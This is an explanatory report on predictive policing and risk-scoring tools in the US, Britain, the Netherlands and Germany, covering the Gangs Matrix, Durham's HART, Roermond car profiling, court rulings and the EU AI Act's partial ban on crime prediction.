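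US Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, told the Associated Press that it uses license plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, under a "stringent, multi-layered policy framework" and constitutional protections. It declined to give details, citing national security. Senator Ed Markey demanded that the agency stop using the cameras and algorithms to monitor individual Americans, according to the Institute for Justice's *Public Interest Law Firm That Uncovered Federal Border Surveillance Scheme* (2025).

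The method may have spread beyond the Border Patrol. *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns* (Stanley, 2026), an article for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describes how an officer stopped Grace Knowles on a road trip in September 2025, supposedly for staying too long in the left lane. She says he told her that he was part of the FBI and that her plate showed suspicious travel patterns. She also says he doubted she had been in New Orleans, because the system had no record of her there, until she showed him a museum pamphlet. If her account is right, he took a gap in the camera data as a sign that she was lying. *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law* (Greenwood, 2026) points out that the cameras also have less controversial uses, such as finding stolen cars.

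### Financial records

In September 2026, 404 Media reported in *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* that the Border Patrol also looks for suspicious patterns in how people handle money. Its Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams work in at least two regions, one on the northern border and one on the southern. They flag names or vehicles to local police, who can then stop people not suspected of a specific crime.

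The evidence comes mainly from the prosecution of Kyle Olson, whom a Montana state trooper stopped in May for an obstructed licence plate. A Border Patrol analyst had reviewed Olson's criminal record and told the state police about "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity". According to Uncovered Investigates (2026), in *The Highway Tip Sheet*, Olson was carrying cannabis products related to his work at a licensed California farm. Prosecutors charged him with driving under the influence and possession with intent to distribute. Reports in September did not include the outcome of the case.

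The tip did lead police to illegal goods, since taking cannabis across state lines is a federal crime. But a legal cannabis business might also produce unusual financial records, particularly if it handles a lot of cash. One successful stop doesn't show how often the same pattern leads police to someone who has only been paid by such a business.

Customs and Border Protection said the work follows the law and privacy rules, but it would not say which financial records it uses or whether it gets warrants for them. EPIC's *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data* argues that the agency may be violating people's privacy rights and calls on Congress to intervene. The agency may not always need a warrant because, as Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* explains, *United States v. Miller* (1976) leaves people with little constitutional protection for records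 they have given to a bank.

In *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, Laperruque (2026) objects that police are supposed to be restrained by the need for suspicion, but are using AI to create it and then using a traffic offence to hide AI's role. Olson's lawyers learned of the analyst only because the evidence disclosed to the defence included a document naming the unit. A driver whom police search and release without charge has no criminal case in which to request such a document.

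## Police lists and risk scores in Britain, 2012 to 2026

From 2012 to 2024, the Metropolitan Police (the Met) used a list of alleged gang members called the Gangs Violence Matrix. People in London had difficulty finding out whether they were on it, just as American drivers rarely learn that an algorithm picked them out. The musician Awate Suleiman tried for more than 30 months. The Met told him he wasn't on the list only after he began legal proceedings, according to Liberty's *Met to overhaul ‘racist’ Gangs Matrix after landmark legal challenge* (2022). Liberty, the human rights group that represented him, could use arguments that American lawyers lack, because British police must show that an intrusion into private life is proportionate and have a legal duty to consider how their work affects racial groups.

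### How the Gangs Matrix worked

The Met created the Matrix after the 2011 riots. According to the Metropolitan Police, officers could add anyone they had identified as a gang member if reliable intelligence from more than one source supported this. The sources could include other agencies or local residents, and the person did not need to have a conviction. A "gang" meant a fairly durable, mostly street-based group of young people who took part in crime and violence and whom others recognised as a group.

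The Met then scored each person on evidence of violence and weapons offences, and on intelligence that they had access to weapons, were involved in gang violence or were at risk from it. It used the score to place them in a red, amber or green band. Like Chicago's list, the Matrix covered likely victims as well as likely offenders.

*Escaping the Matrix* (Ffrench and Whitfield, 2024), by a campaigner and a lawyer who worked on the case against the Met, argues that the criteria were vague and that police labelled young people as gang members because of their friends. Being the victim of a crime that police thought was gang-related could be enough. The Met shared the information with councils, housing providers, schools, the benefits department and immigration officials, among others. One family received a letter threatening eviction unless their son, who had been dead for more than a year,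 left his gang.

MOPAC's *Review of the Metropolitan Police Service Gangs Violence Matrix* (2022), by the London mayor's policing office, gives the make-up of the list each October:

| | 2013 | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listed | 3,331 | 3,783 | 2,012 |
| Black | 78% | 78% | 80% |
| White | 13% | 13% | 12% |
| Under 18 | 19% | 14% | 8% |
| In custody | 29% | 32% | 37% |
| Green band | 54% | 64% | 65% |

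By December 2021 the list was down to 1,933 people, about half its peak in August 2017. Almost all were male. Black people made up about 14% of London's population in the 2021 census.

The general population is a poor benchmark for a list of violent offenders, just as the New York police had argued it was for their stops. MOPAC therefore compared the people on the Matrix with those in police records of violence. Young Black males were still over-represented on the Matrix, though the gap was smaller for more serious violence. In cases where police had identified a threat to someone's life, about 74% of suspects and victims were Black males. However, there were few such cases, and they came disproportionately from certain boroughs.

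MOPAC also modelled who was placed on the list. A person's record of offending was the strongest predictor, especially robbery, repeat offending and offending in groups. Age and sex mattered too, and ethnicity still made some difference after the model accounted for the other factors. This suggests that the list reflected more than criminal records. It doesn't show whether officers were prejudiced, because they may have known things that the model left out. The model also can't correct for any bias in the records.

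The Met said the Matrix saved lives. In an analysis of 7,000 people, convictions, cautions and warnings rose before police added them to the list, fell sharply while they were on it, and fell more gradually after police removed them. But police would tend to add people when their offending was at its worst, so some fall was likely anyway. Many also went to prison, where they had little chance to take part in street violence. According to Suleiman, the mayor's researchers said they had allowed for people growing older, but he found this unconvincing. A comparison with similar people whom police had left off the list, like the one RAND made in Chicago, would have been better evidence.

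### The Information Commissioner and the settlement

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, began investigating the Metropolitan Police's Gangs Matrix database in October 2017 after Amnesty International raised concerns. In November 2018 it found "multiple and serious breaches" of the law but accepted that the database had a valid purpose, according to its statement, *ICO finds Metropolitan Police Service’s Gangs Matrix breached data protection laws* (copy in Dissent, 2018). The Met had six months to comply.

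IAPP's *ICO finds MPS use of Gangs Matrix violates data protection laws* reported that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) found that the Matrix did not distinguish victims from perpetrators and that the Metropolitan Police shared too much information. Local Government Lawyer's *ICO says Metropolitan Police have complied with Gangs Matrix enforcement notice* reported that the ICO also found that the Matrix had lacked effective central oversight for years, and found no assessment showing that the Met had considered discrimination or equality of opportunity. In response, the Met removed 374 people from the Matrix.

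A December 2018 review for the mayor of London called a gangs matrix a necessary tool, but found that the share of young Black males on the Metropolitan Police's list was "disproportionate to their likelihood of criminality and victimisation", as quoted in OnLondon's *Metropolitan Police recommended to ‘comprehensively overhaul’ its Gangs Matrix database*. The review made nine recommendations. Three years later the list was much shorter, but the proportion of Black people on it was the same.

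Suleiman and UNJUST UK, a campaign group that Ffrench founded, challenged the Matrix in court. Ffrench and Whitfield date the challenge to January 2021, while Computer Weekly's *Met police removes nearly two thirds of people from Gangs Matrix* dates it to February 2022. In November 2022 a Liberty lawyer said the Met had defended the claim "for over a year", which fits the earlier date better.

The Met settled that month, days before the hearing. It conceded that the Matrix had breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. The Met "did not have clear, published, legally enforceable policies" for the Matrix until 31 October 2022, and it could not show that the intrusion was proportionate. It accepted that the list contained a disproportionate number of Black people but did not admit racial discrimination. As in Pasco County, the settlement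 meant that no judge ruled on the disputed questions.

The Met had already removed more than 1,100 people in the green band, 65% of everyone then listed, according to its *Gangs Violence Matrix to be redesigned as focus on tackling violence continues* (2022). It also agreed to tell people, if they asked, whether they were or had been on the list, unless a specific legal exemption applied. It had previously refused to confirm or deny this to anyone. The change did little for people who never asked because they had no idea they might be listed.

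### The Violence Harm Assessment

The Met stopped using the Matrix on 13 February 2024 and planned to destroy the data a year later. Its replacement, the Violence Harm Assessment, scores people by the harm their offences cause and does not depend on a gang label. It uses harm indices from Cambridge University and the national statistics office, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met to use Violence Harm Assessment to identify most harmful individuals*. Ffrench and Whitfield acknowledge that the new tool is more systematic, that people stay on the list for a limited time and that the Met doesn't share it with other agencies. They still call the tool discriminatory because 67% of the people on the list in May 2024 were Black.

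The Metropolitan Police's *Violence Harm Assessment figures* (2026) show 1,632 people on the list on 3 July 2026. Officers described 62% of them as Black, while 45% described themselves that way, or 53% of those who gave an answer. Some of the difference is probably due to people of mixed heritage, for whom officers have no separate code.

The new list changes faster than the Matrix did. In the four months to July 2026, 770 people joined it and 710 dropped off. About 28% of those listed were under 18, compared with 8% on the Matrix in October 2021.

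### The equality duty

The Met publishes these figures under the public sector equality duty. The duty, set out in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate unlawful discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups.

The leading case on software is *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), which concerned live facial recognition. The Court of Appeal held that the force had breached the public sector equality duty because it had never tried to find out whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. The manufacturer wouldn't disclose its training data, but the court held that trade secrets do not excuse the police from their duty. Edward Bridges, who brought the case, did not have to prove that the software was biased.

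The same reasoning should apply to a risk score. A force would have to check the tool for racial bias before using it and keep checking afterwards. Publishing the racial make-up of a list is a start, but it doesn't show whether the Black people on it are as likely to commit serious violence as the white people. If they are less likely to, the force is probably listing Black people on weaker grounds, though averages can mislead here, as they can with hit rates.

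The duty governs how police make a decision, so a force that finds a disparity and considers it properly may still keep the tool. A separate rule against *indirect discrimination* limits what police can decide. If a neutral practice puts a racial group at a particular disadvantage, the police must show that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. This rule resembles the disparate-impact test that the US Justice Department abandoned in 2025, except that in Britain the people affected can sue.

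### Durham's HART

Durham police used a more sophisticated model than the Matrix to decide which arrested people could avoid prosecution. They built the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) with Cambridge University and began using it in 2016. It forecast what each person would do over the next two years:

- High risk meant a serious offence, such as murder, robbery or a sexual crime.
- Moderate risk meant some other offence.
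- Low risk meant no offence.

People in the moderate band could join Checkpoint, a programme that let them avoid prosecution if they kept to a four-month contract. People forecast as high risk were not eligible, though officers could overrule the model.

HART was a *random forest* made up of 509 decision trees. Each tree used a series of yes-or-no questions, perhaps about age and then about the time since the last offence, to place the person in one of the three bands. The most common result across the trees became the forecast. The designers trained the trees on about 104,000 periods in custody between 2008 and 2012, using 34 pieces of information. Most concerned the person's criminal history, and race was not among them.

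Two of the inputs, the first part of the postcode and a category from Mosaic, concerned where people lived. Mosaic is a marketing product in which the credit company Experian sorts households into types such as "Asian Heritage" and "Disconnected Youth". In 2018 the privacy group Big Brother Watch publicised the use of Mosaic and argued that it brought crude stereotypes into decisions about prosecution. Marion Oswald and colleagues, including two people who had worked on HART, had separately warned that postcodes could create a feedback loop, and wrote that an updated version of HART was meant to drop one of the two location inputs.

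The designers deliberately made HART overestimate risk. They considered it worse to call a future murderer low risk than to call a harmless person high risk, so they set the model to make about two cautious errors for every dangerous one. This was a value judgment, and they at least stated it openly. People whom the model wrongly put in the high band lost the chance to avoid prosecution.

The BBC reported in 2017 that HART's low-risk forecasts had been 98% accurate and its high-risk forecasts 88% accurate. Those figures count only the most extreme errors. In a test on cases from 2013, 98% of people rated low risk did not go on to commit a serious offence, and 88% of people rated high risk committed an offence of some kind. But HART put only 63% of people in the right band. About a third of those it rated high risk committed a serious offence. Of all the people who committed a serious offence,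 it had rated just over half as high risk.

HART's accuracy could probably not be tested separately for each race, because more than 95% of the area's residents are white. Figures obtained by Fair Trials, a justice campaign group, show that Durham police used HART on 12,200 people, some more than once, and that about 15% of the 22,265 assessments were high risk. The police stopped using it in September 2020. They cited the resources needed to keep refining the model and to meet ethical and legal requirements, and did not say they had found it biased.

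### Amnesty's count of forecasting tools

Amnesty International UK published *Automated Racism*, a study of police forecasting, on 20 February 2025. *Automated Racism* found that at least 33 forces, nearly three-quarters of those in the UK, had used predictive tools. Amnesty counted 32 forces that had used place-based tools and, according to Computer Weekly, 11 with person-based tools. Some forces had used both.

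Amnesty argued that these tools were trained on data from discriminatory policing and so directed officers back to poor and minority communities. There is good evidence of a racial gap in some of that data. In the year to March 2023, police in England and Wales searched Black people about four times as often per head as white people. But this gap affects forecasts based on burglary reports less than those based on searches or drug arrests. The count of 33 forces therefore does not show how many had biased forecasts.

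The National Police Chiefs' Council replied that the public would expect forces to concentrate on areas with the most reported crime, and defended hot-spot patrols as an effective deterrent. Computer Weekly published the reply in *UK police forces ‘supercharging racism’ with predictive policing*. The Home Office gave no response on the record. The council's reply is a reasonable defence of many place-based tools, but it doesn't cover the forces that score individuals.

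In Bristol, the council and Avon and Somerset Police built models that gave risk scores to adults and children. Their database covered more than 90% of the city's population and included mental health records, teenage pregnancies and free school meals, according to Cardoso (2026) in *Police use of AI*. Officials shut down two of the models after years of use because the scores were inaccurate. The force had an ethics group to review such systems but disclosed in 2023 that the group had never met, because no model had raised a potential ethical issue.

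### Predicting homicide

In April 2025 Statewatch revealed that the Ministry of Justice had been studying whether government data could predict who would kill. The ministry first called this the Homicide Prediction Project and later renamed it "Sharing data to improve risk assessment". The project began under Rishi Sunak's government and used records from the probation service, Greater Manchester Police and the Met. Documents obtained by Statewatch indicated that the data covered between 100,000 and 500,000 people and could include ethnicity, mental health, addiction and self-harm.

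The ministry said the project was only research, meant to understand the risk that people on probation would commit serious violence and whether more data would improve the assessments that probation officers already made. Statewatch believed that the data also covered victims and other people without convictions. The ministry denied this and said it had used data only on people with at least one conviction. The digital rights organisation Open Rights Group cites the project in its *End Pre-Crime* campaign for a ban.

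Homicide is so rare that even a very good model would mostly flag people who will never kill. These false alarms might be acceptable if a flag led to more help from a probation officer, but not if it kept someone in prison.

### PoliceAI and the search for rules

In June 2026 the government announced the launch of PoliceAI, a national centre for police in England and Wales. According to IBTimes UK's *PoliceAI* (2026), its main purpose is to speed up investigations by automating work such as transcription, sorting evidence and analysing case files. The government hopes to free up the equivalent of 3,000 officers. None of those tasks involves forecasting crime, though an error in a transcript or summary could affect a prosecution.

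Around the same time, Probable Futures, a research project led by Oswald, published a map of more than 70 AI tools in use by police in England and Wales. The map covers many kinds of AI, so its total cannot be compared with Amnesty's count of forecasting systems. It lets outsiders find out which tools their local force uses, information that no law had required the police to provide in one place.

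Some newer projects involve Palantir, whose software New Orleans and Los Angeles had used. The Met piloted Palantir's Foundry platform, and Adshead (2026), in *Met Palantir pilot*, identified gaps in how the force's data protection assessment covered surveillance, transparency and consultation with staff. Palantir was also developing tools to help British investigators analyse mobile phone data, according to Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026). These projects seem to combine and search records rather than score people for future crimes. But Bristol's scores also started with a large combined database, so police could later use the same records to make forecasts.

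Parliament has not banned predictive policing. In June 2025 Siân Berry, a Green MP, proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would have prohibited it, but the House of Commons passed the bill without the amendment. The same month, the Data (Use and Access) Act relaxed restrictions on decisions made entirely by computer, subject to safeguards such as human review. The change may have little effect on most police scores, since an officer usually makes the final decision. The European Union's partial ban on crime prediction does not apply in Britain.

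The Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, argued in June 2026 that forces shouldn't have to wait for legislation whenever they want to use a new technology. Cardoso, who works for Liberty, agreed that a new law for every tool would be impractical. She proposed a single framework for all of them, with a regulator able to enforce it, and wanted PoliceAI to have that power. She also suggested that the government fund a new police tool only if the force can show it is effective, safe and compatible with people's rights. In September, Liberty's *The harms are here* (2026) was still warning that the government was expanding police AI without proper safeguards.

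## Court rulings and the partial ban in the European Union, 2017 to 2026

Since February 2025 the European Union has banned some forecasts of who will commit crimes, but police may still forecast where crimes will happen. Dutch police had already tried both kinds of forecast. In 2017 they extended a crime map from Amsterdam to the whole country, and in 2019 they began scoring cars heading to a shopping centre in Roermond, on the German border.

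### The Dutch crime map

Willems, in *CAS*, a presentation from 2014, explained how he had built the Crime Anticipation System for the Amsterdam police. He divided the area into squares 125 metres wide and left out empty ones, such as pasture and open water, which left 11,500. For each square he collected three years of data at two-week intervals:

- recent crimes there and in neighbouring squares
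- the number of bars, banks and other businesses
- the distance to the nearest motorway exit
- demographic and economic statistics
- the distance to the nearest known offenders.

A neural network, a model that learns patterns from examples, then estimated the chance of a crime in each square over the next two weeks. The map coloured the riskiest 3% of the area, and other maps showed where the risk was greatest in each eight-hour shift.

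Willems gave a simplified version for burglary, in which each row adds a condition to the one above:

| What the police know about a square | Chance of a burglary within two weeks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.4% |
| It had a burglary in the past three months | 4.7% |
| The ten nearest known burglars are on average less than 400 metres away | 6.1% |
| It had a burglary in the past four weeks | 7.2% |

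Even a square that met every condition had about a 93% chance of no burglary. In one fortnight in early 2014, the coloured squares contained 45 of the area's 218 burglaries, about seven times the number expected in randomly placed squares. Willems did not compare the squares with the hot-spot maps that Amsterdam's analysts already made.

The third row could introduce bias even if victims everywhere reported burglaries equally often, because a burglar becomes "known" only when the police identify him. Suppose two streets have had the same number of burglaries and have equally many burglars living nearby, but police have identified more of the burglars near the first street. The model will rate that street as riskier.

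Sources disagree about which demographic data the system used. Vice (2020) listed the number of "non-Western immigrants" among the variables, along with one-parent households and people on benefits. But Willems had said that the system left out ethnicity because it was a "politically incorrect variable", according to *Dutch police to use data mining to predict burglary and muggings* (DutchNews, 2017). Both could be right if the police had dropped the immigrant figure by then. The police kept using neighbourhood statistics on income, age and household composition until 2022, according to the justice minister's answers to parliament in *Vragen van het lid El Abassi* (El Abassi and Van Weel, 2026). Even without the immigrant figure, income can act as a proxy for ethnicity where migrants tend to live in poorer areas.

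The last version was simpler. It counted recent incidents in and around each square and the known suspects living nearby, according to *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, the tool's entry in the government's Algorithm Register. Van Weel told parliament that the crime data came from reports by residents and businesses. This was an important safeguard, but the count of suspects still depended on whom the police had identified.

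DutchNews reported that the Amsterdam trials had been successful enough to justify a national system. Amnesty International's *We Sense Trouble* (2020), however, says the evaluation of a pilot in four police districts found no evidence that the system was effective. Both claims can be true, because a map can predict burglaries well without helping police prevent them.

The police began phasing the system out on 1 December 2025, and the newspaper NRC reported the following February that they had quietly abandoned it. Van Weel said that its exact operational value had been unclear, that its criteria no longer met the police's standards for algorithms, and that fixing the problems would have taken too much effort to be worthwhile. He said the police had received no indication of actual discrimination. But when an MP asked whether he could rule out that the system had increased surveillance in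 neighbourhoods with many residents of migrant background, he said only that it might have led to closer supervision of some areas. He gave no figures by neighbourhood.

### Scoring cars in Roermond

Roermond has about 42,000 residents, and its outlet shopping centre attracts 8 million visitors a year. The police there recorded between 310 and 449 people a year as suspected pickpockets or shoplifters. About 60% were Dutch and about 22% had an Eastern European nationality. But the police aimed their project at "mobile banditry", which they defined as property crime by travelling foreign groups, explicitly excluding Dutch offenders. Their internal study also associated mobile banditry with Roma, although the Dutch police do not record suspects' ethnicity.

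Cameras photographed number plates and identified each car's make, model and colour. An algorithm added up points for features that matched the target profile, and a score above the threshold produced a "hit", which went to patrol officers. The police kept the full profile secret. From interviews and documents, Amnesty concluded that it probably included these features:

- several people in the car
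- a route from Germany towards the shopping centre
- a Romanian or German number plate
- a small white German rental car, three to five years old
- a link to earlier crime, or a stolen car or false plates.

Amnesty called this automated ethnic profiling. Ferdinand Grapperhaus, then justice minister, rejected the charge in *Brief van de Minister van Justitie en Veiligheid* (Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, 2020). He acknowledged that the profile used cars' country of origin and listed three countries, but said that the distinction was lawful and that a prosecutor had judged it proportionate. He told an MP in *Vragen van het lid Buitenweg* (Buitenweg and Grapperhaus, 2020) that ethnicity was not part of the profile. He also said that officers never stopped a car because of a single feature and made their own decision after seeing it.

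Police may reasonably look for the methods of an organised gang, but the nationality rule is harder to defend, even as a way of catching thieves. In November 2019 the police themselves said that Eastern European thieves rarely drove cars with Eastern European plates and mostly used German ones. The police chose to focus on foreigners when they defined the crime, not because of skewed arrest data, and their own figures showed that most suspects were Dutch.

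Almost everyone who matched the profile would have been innocent. There were at most 90 Eastern European suspects a year. If police caught only one thief in ten, 900 of the 8 million visitors came to steal, or about one in 8,900. Even if people who matched the profile were 100 times as likely to be thieves as the average visitor, only about one in 89 would have been a thief.

In the last quarter of 2019 the system produced 199 hits, and officers checked 20 of the cars. Grapperhaus said that about half the cars checked that year had been "correctly selected" on the basis of the profile. This figure probably does not measure how often checks found evidence of theft, because Amnesty explains that the police called a hit positive if the people in the car matched the target profile. The police also assumed they had deterred a thief if a car left Roermond after a check, though the driver might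 only have been passing through.

Amnesty warned of a feedback loop in which a check would link a car to mobile banditry in police databases and raise its score the next time, even if officers had found nothing. Grapperhaus disputed this, saying that a car went on a whitelist after a check found nothing and then no longer produced hits. If the whitelist worked as he described, it would have protected that driver from repeated stops, but not other innocent drivers with the same kind of car and plates.

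He also denied that the project was predictive policing, calling it "risk assessment based on profiles". Oudshoorn (2021), in *Reactie Amnesty International op kabinetsreactie rapport ‘We Sense Trouble’*, objected that this is exactly what researchers mean by predictive policing. She was right that a score for how likely a car's occupants are to steal is a person-based prediction.

Dutch courts have set some limits on such stops. In 2016 the Supreme Court let police use a traffic stop to investigate crime as long as they also checked compliance with traffic rules, much as the US Supreme Court had in *Whren*. But in June 2020 an appeals court ruled that police could not use this power to single out cars with Eastern European plates without another objective reason to stop them. Grapperhaus said the Roermond officers relied on different powers. The project had already stalled during the pandemic,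 and the Taipei Times (2021) gives October 2020 as its end. That month an MP proposed a motion against any police algorithm that used ethnicity or nationality as a risk factor (Van Beukering-Huijbregts, 2020, *Motie van het lid Van Beukering-Huijbregts c.s.*).

### The German ruling on police data analysis

Germany's highest court ruled on a different practice, in which police search and combine records they already hold. Hesse and Hamburg had both passed laws allowing this. Hesse used Palantir software under the name hessenDATA, but Hamburg had not yet used the technology. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil rights group, challenged both laws.

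Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in *Automated data analysis* (2023) that each automated analysis of stored data interferes with the right to *informational self-determination* of everyone whose data it uses, even though the police already have the data. This right gives people a say over how others use their personal data. The court derives it from the German constitution's protection of human dignity and personal freedom.

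For example, a woman might report a burglary and leave her phone number. Years later, police investigating a gang could run software that finds the same number in a suspect's call log, because he once sold her a bicycle. The number she gave to help solve the burglary would then connect her to the gang case.

The court held that such analysis can be legal, but that it needs a stronger justification the more it intrudes. How much it intrudes depends on the type and amount of data and on the method. Software that looks up one name intrudes less than software that searches for patterns across millions of records. The court also considered an analysis more intrusive if the program was prone to error or discrimination, or if it was hard to trace how the program reached a result. It was particularly wary of systems that learn their own patterns.

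The Hesse and Hamburg laws failed because they allowed far-reaching analysis to prevent serious crimes without requiring an identifiable danger, and put few limits on the data or methods. The court struck down Hamburg's provision at once and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to replace its own.

The ruling was about privacy, so nobody had to prove that the software treated one ethnic group worse than another. That made the case easier to win than a discrimination claim would have been. But a state can meet the court's conditions and still run a system that burdens minorities, for instance because officers stop them more often and so hold more records about them.

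The ruling changed state laws more than it reduced the use of the software. Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023) reports that on the day of the judgment, Bavaria's interior minister stressed that the court had accepted automated analysis in principle, and he promised a legal basis for his state's own Palantir system. Hesse amended its law in 2023. AlgorithmWatch reports that Bavaria tested its system on personal data before it had a specific law, which the state's data protection commissioner considered unlawful. Bavaria passed such a law in 2024, and the civil rights group challenged that one too in July 2025. Baden-Württemberg authorised similar analysis in November 2025.

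### Article 5(1)(d), phrase by phrase

Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act has directly restricted crime prediction since 2 February 2025, but almost every phrase in it limits what it covers.

The ban covers only an "AI system". A points score that an officer can add up by hand, like the one Los Angeles used for chronic offenders, probably doesn't qualify. This limit matters because, according to Ferris and Lyall (2025) in *New Technology, Old Injustice*, a report for Statewatch, most of the systems European police use rely on classic statistical methods rather than AI.

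The ban covers "risk assessments of natural persons", meaning individual people, so it does not apply to a map of likely burglaries, which assesses no one in particular. The risk must also be that the person will commit a criminal offence, so a forecast of who will be a victim is not covered.

The ban applies only if the assessment is "based solely on" profiling or the person's personality traits and characteristics. *Profiling* means using software to evaluate someone from personal data, for example to predict their behaviour. The Act's preamble gives nationality, place of residence, debt and type of car as examples of characteristics that are not enough by themselves to justify an assessment. "Solely" is the most disputed word, because a police force might try to avoid the ban by adding one more piece of information.

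Finally, the ban exempts AI that supports a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime. That assessment must be "already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity", so an officer who merely approves a computer's score does not meet the condition. AlgorithmWatch summarises the exception more broadly, as permission to use predictions that support human decisions.

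The Roermond project would be a difficult case. It judged people partly by their car and its country of origin, which is close to what the preamble describes. But the police could argue that simple profile rules are not AI, or that a match with a stolen car is an objective fact. The second argument would apply only to stolen cars, so it would not cover a family in an ordinary German car.

### Three invented tools

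In February 2025, the European Commission published non-binding guidelines that help show how the prohibitions would apply.

The first tool is a patrol map that marks the squares where burglary is most likely on a given night. Under the guidelines, the ban generally does not cover place-based prediction. If the police used the map to give each resident of a marked square a higher risk score, they would be assessing individuals and the ban could apply. It would not apply to an officer who looked at the map and decided to stop more people there.

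The second tool analyzes a man's social media posts, rates him as impulsive and hostile, and predicts that he will commit an assault. This is prohibited because the prediction is based only on his personality traits, and a detective's approval would not make it lawful.

The third tool helps detectives who already have a man's fingerprint from a broken window and footage of him nearby. It combines this evidence with his record to estimate how likely he is to have taken part in the burglary. The exception allows this because the investigation began with facts about a particular crime. The police could not score everyone in their database first and look for evidence afterwards.

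A score like Chicago's, based on age and past arrests, falls somewhere between the second and third. Its inputs together form a profile, but a police force might call a recent weapons arrest an objective fact. Under the guidelines, any additional information must be real, substantial and meaningful. Courts will have to decide whether a past arrest can justify a forecast about a different crime.

Human review is more useful when the reviewer can check a tool's output. AlgorithmWatch notes that from August 2018 to March 2019, staff at Germany's federal police office checked about 94,000 automated matches from airline passenger data and found only 277 correct. The reviewers prevented many errors because they could compare the matches with other records. An officer reviewing a prediction that someone will commit robbery next year has no way to check it yet.

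### What the high-risk rules require

Many tools not covered by the ban are classed as "high-risk" under the Act. These include systems that estimate a person's risk of becoming a victim and systems that use more than a profile to predict offending. Developers must test each system's data and accuracy, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Police must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using such a system. These checks could uncover the kind of problem that Chicago's inspector general found only after the programme had closed.

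The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

Like the ban, the AI Act's high-risk categories for predicting crime cover predictions about people, so an ordinary map of where to patrol seems to be neither banned nor high-risk. Much of the American dispute was about this kind of tool. A European city could therefore buy a product like PredPol's without the checks that the Act requires for software that scores people.

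### The campaign for a wider ban

Fair Trials' *Artificial intelligence (AI), data and criminal justice* describes the Act as a partial ban, won after a campaign for a broader one. Ferris and Lyall also want to prohibit place-based systems, as Santa Cruz did. They draw on research in Belgium, France, Germany and Spain to argue that these systems reproduce discrimination already present in police records and that people rarely learn that a forecast has affected them. They argue that maps can have the same effect even if they are based on surroundings, such as metro stations and fast-food outlets, instead of past crimes.

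There is strong evidence of discrimination in police stops. France's human rights ombudsman found that young men perceived as Black or Arab were 20 times as likely to be stopped as the rest of the population. A Belgian officer told researchers, "We've got to discriminate, because otherwise, we wouldn't catch anyone." This discrimination is a good reason not to base forecasts on stops, but a weaker reason to reject a map based on victims' reports.

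In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on risk profiling in policing, migration and social security. Its *Risk Profiling Systems Used to Identify Potential Offenders Breach International Law* (2026) defines risk profiling as assessing whether a person or group is likely to break a law or rule. The proposed ban would cover simple rules as well as AI, and would apply even when humans were involved in the decision (Amnesty International, 2026). This would close the two largest gaps in the EU's ban on scoring people. Amnesty's Alexander Laufer argued that data about people are never objective and that "there is no technical way to fix societal issues".

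Police and ministers reply that they have to decide where to send officers and whom to investigate, and should use the best information available. Colonel Patrick Perrot, who coordinates AI for France's gendarmerie, said anticipation had become "a determining factor in the field of crime". Grapperhaus defended the Roermond project in part by arguing that police could learn from experimenting with new technology. When asked in 2026 whether he would restrict predictive systems further, Van Weel said the AI Act was enough.

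The Dutch projects only weakly support the police case, since neither was shown to reduce crime. Laufer's objection is also limited, because an officer's judgement is no more objective than the data. Banning scores would remove one way that past discrimination leads to new suspicion, but it would not affect the Belgian officer, who profiled people without software.
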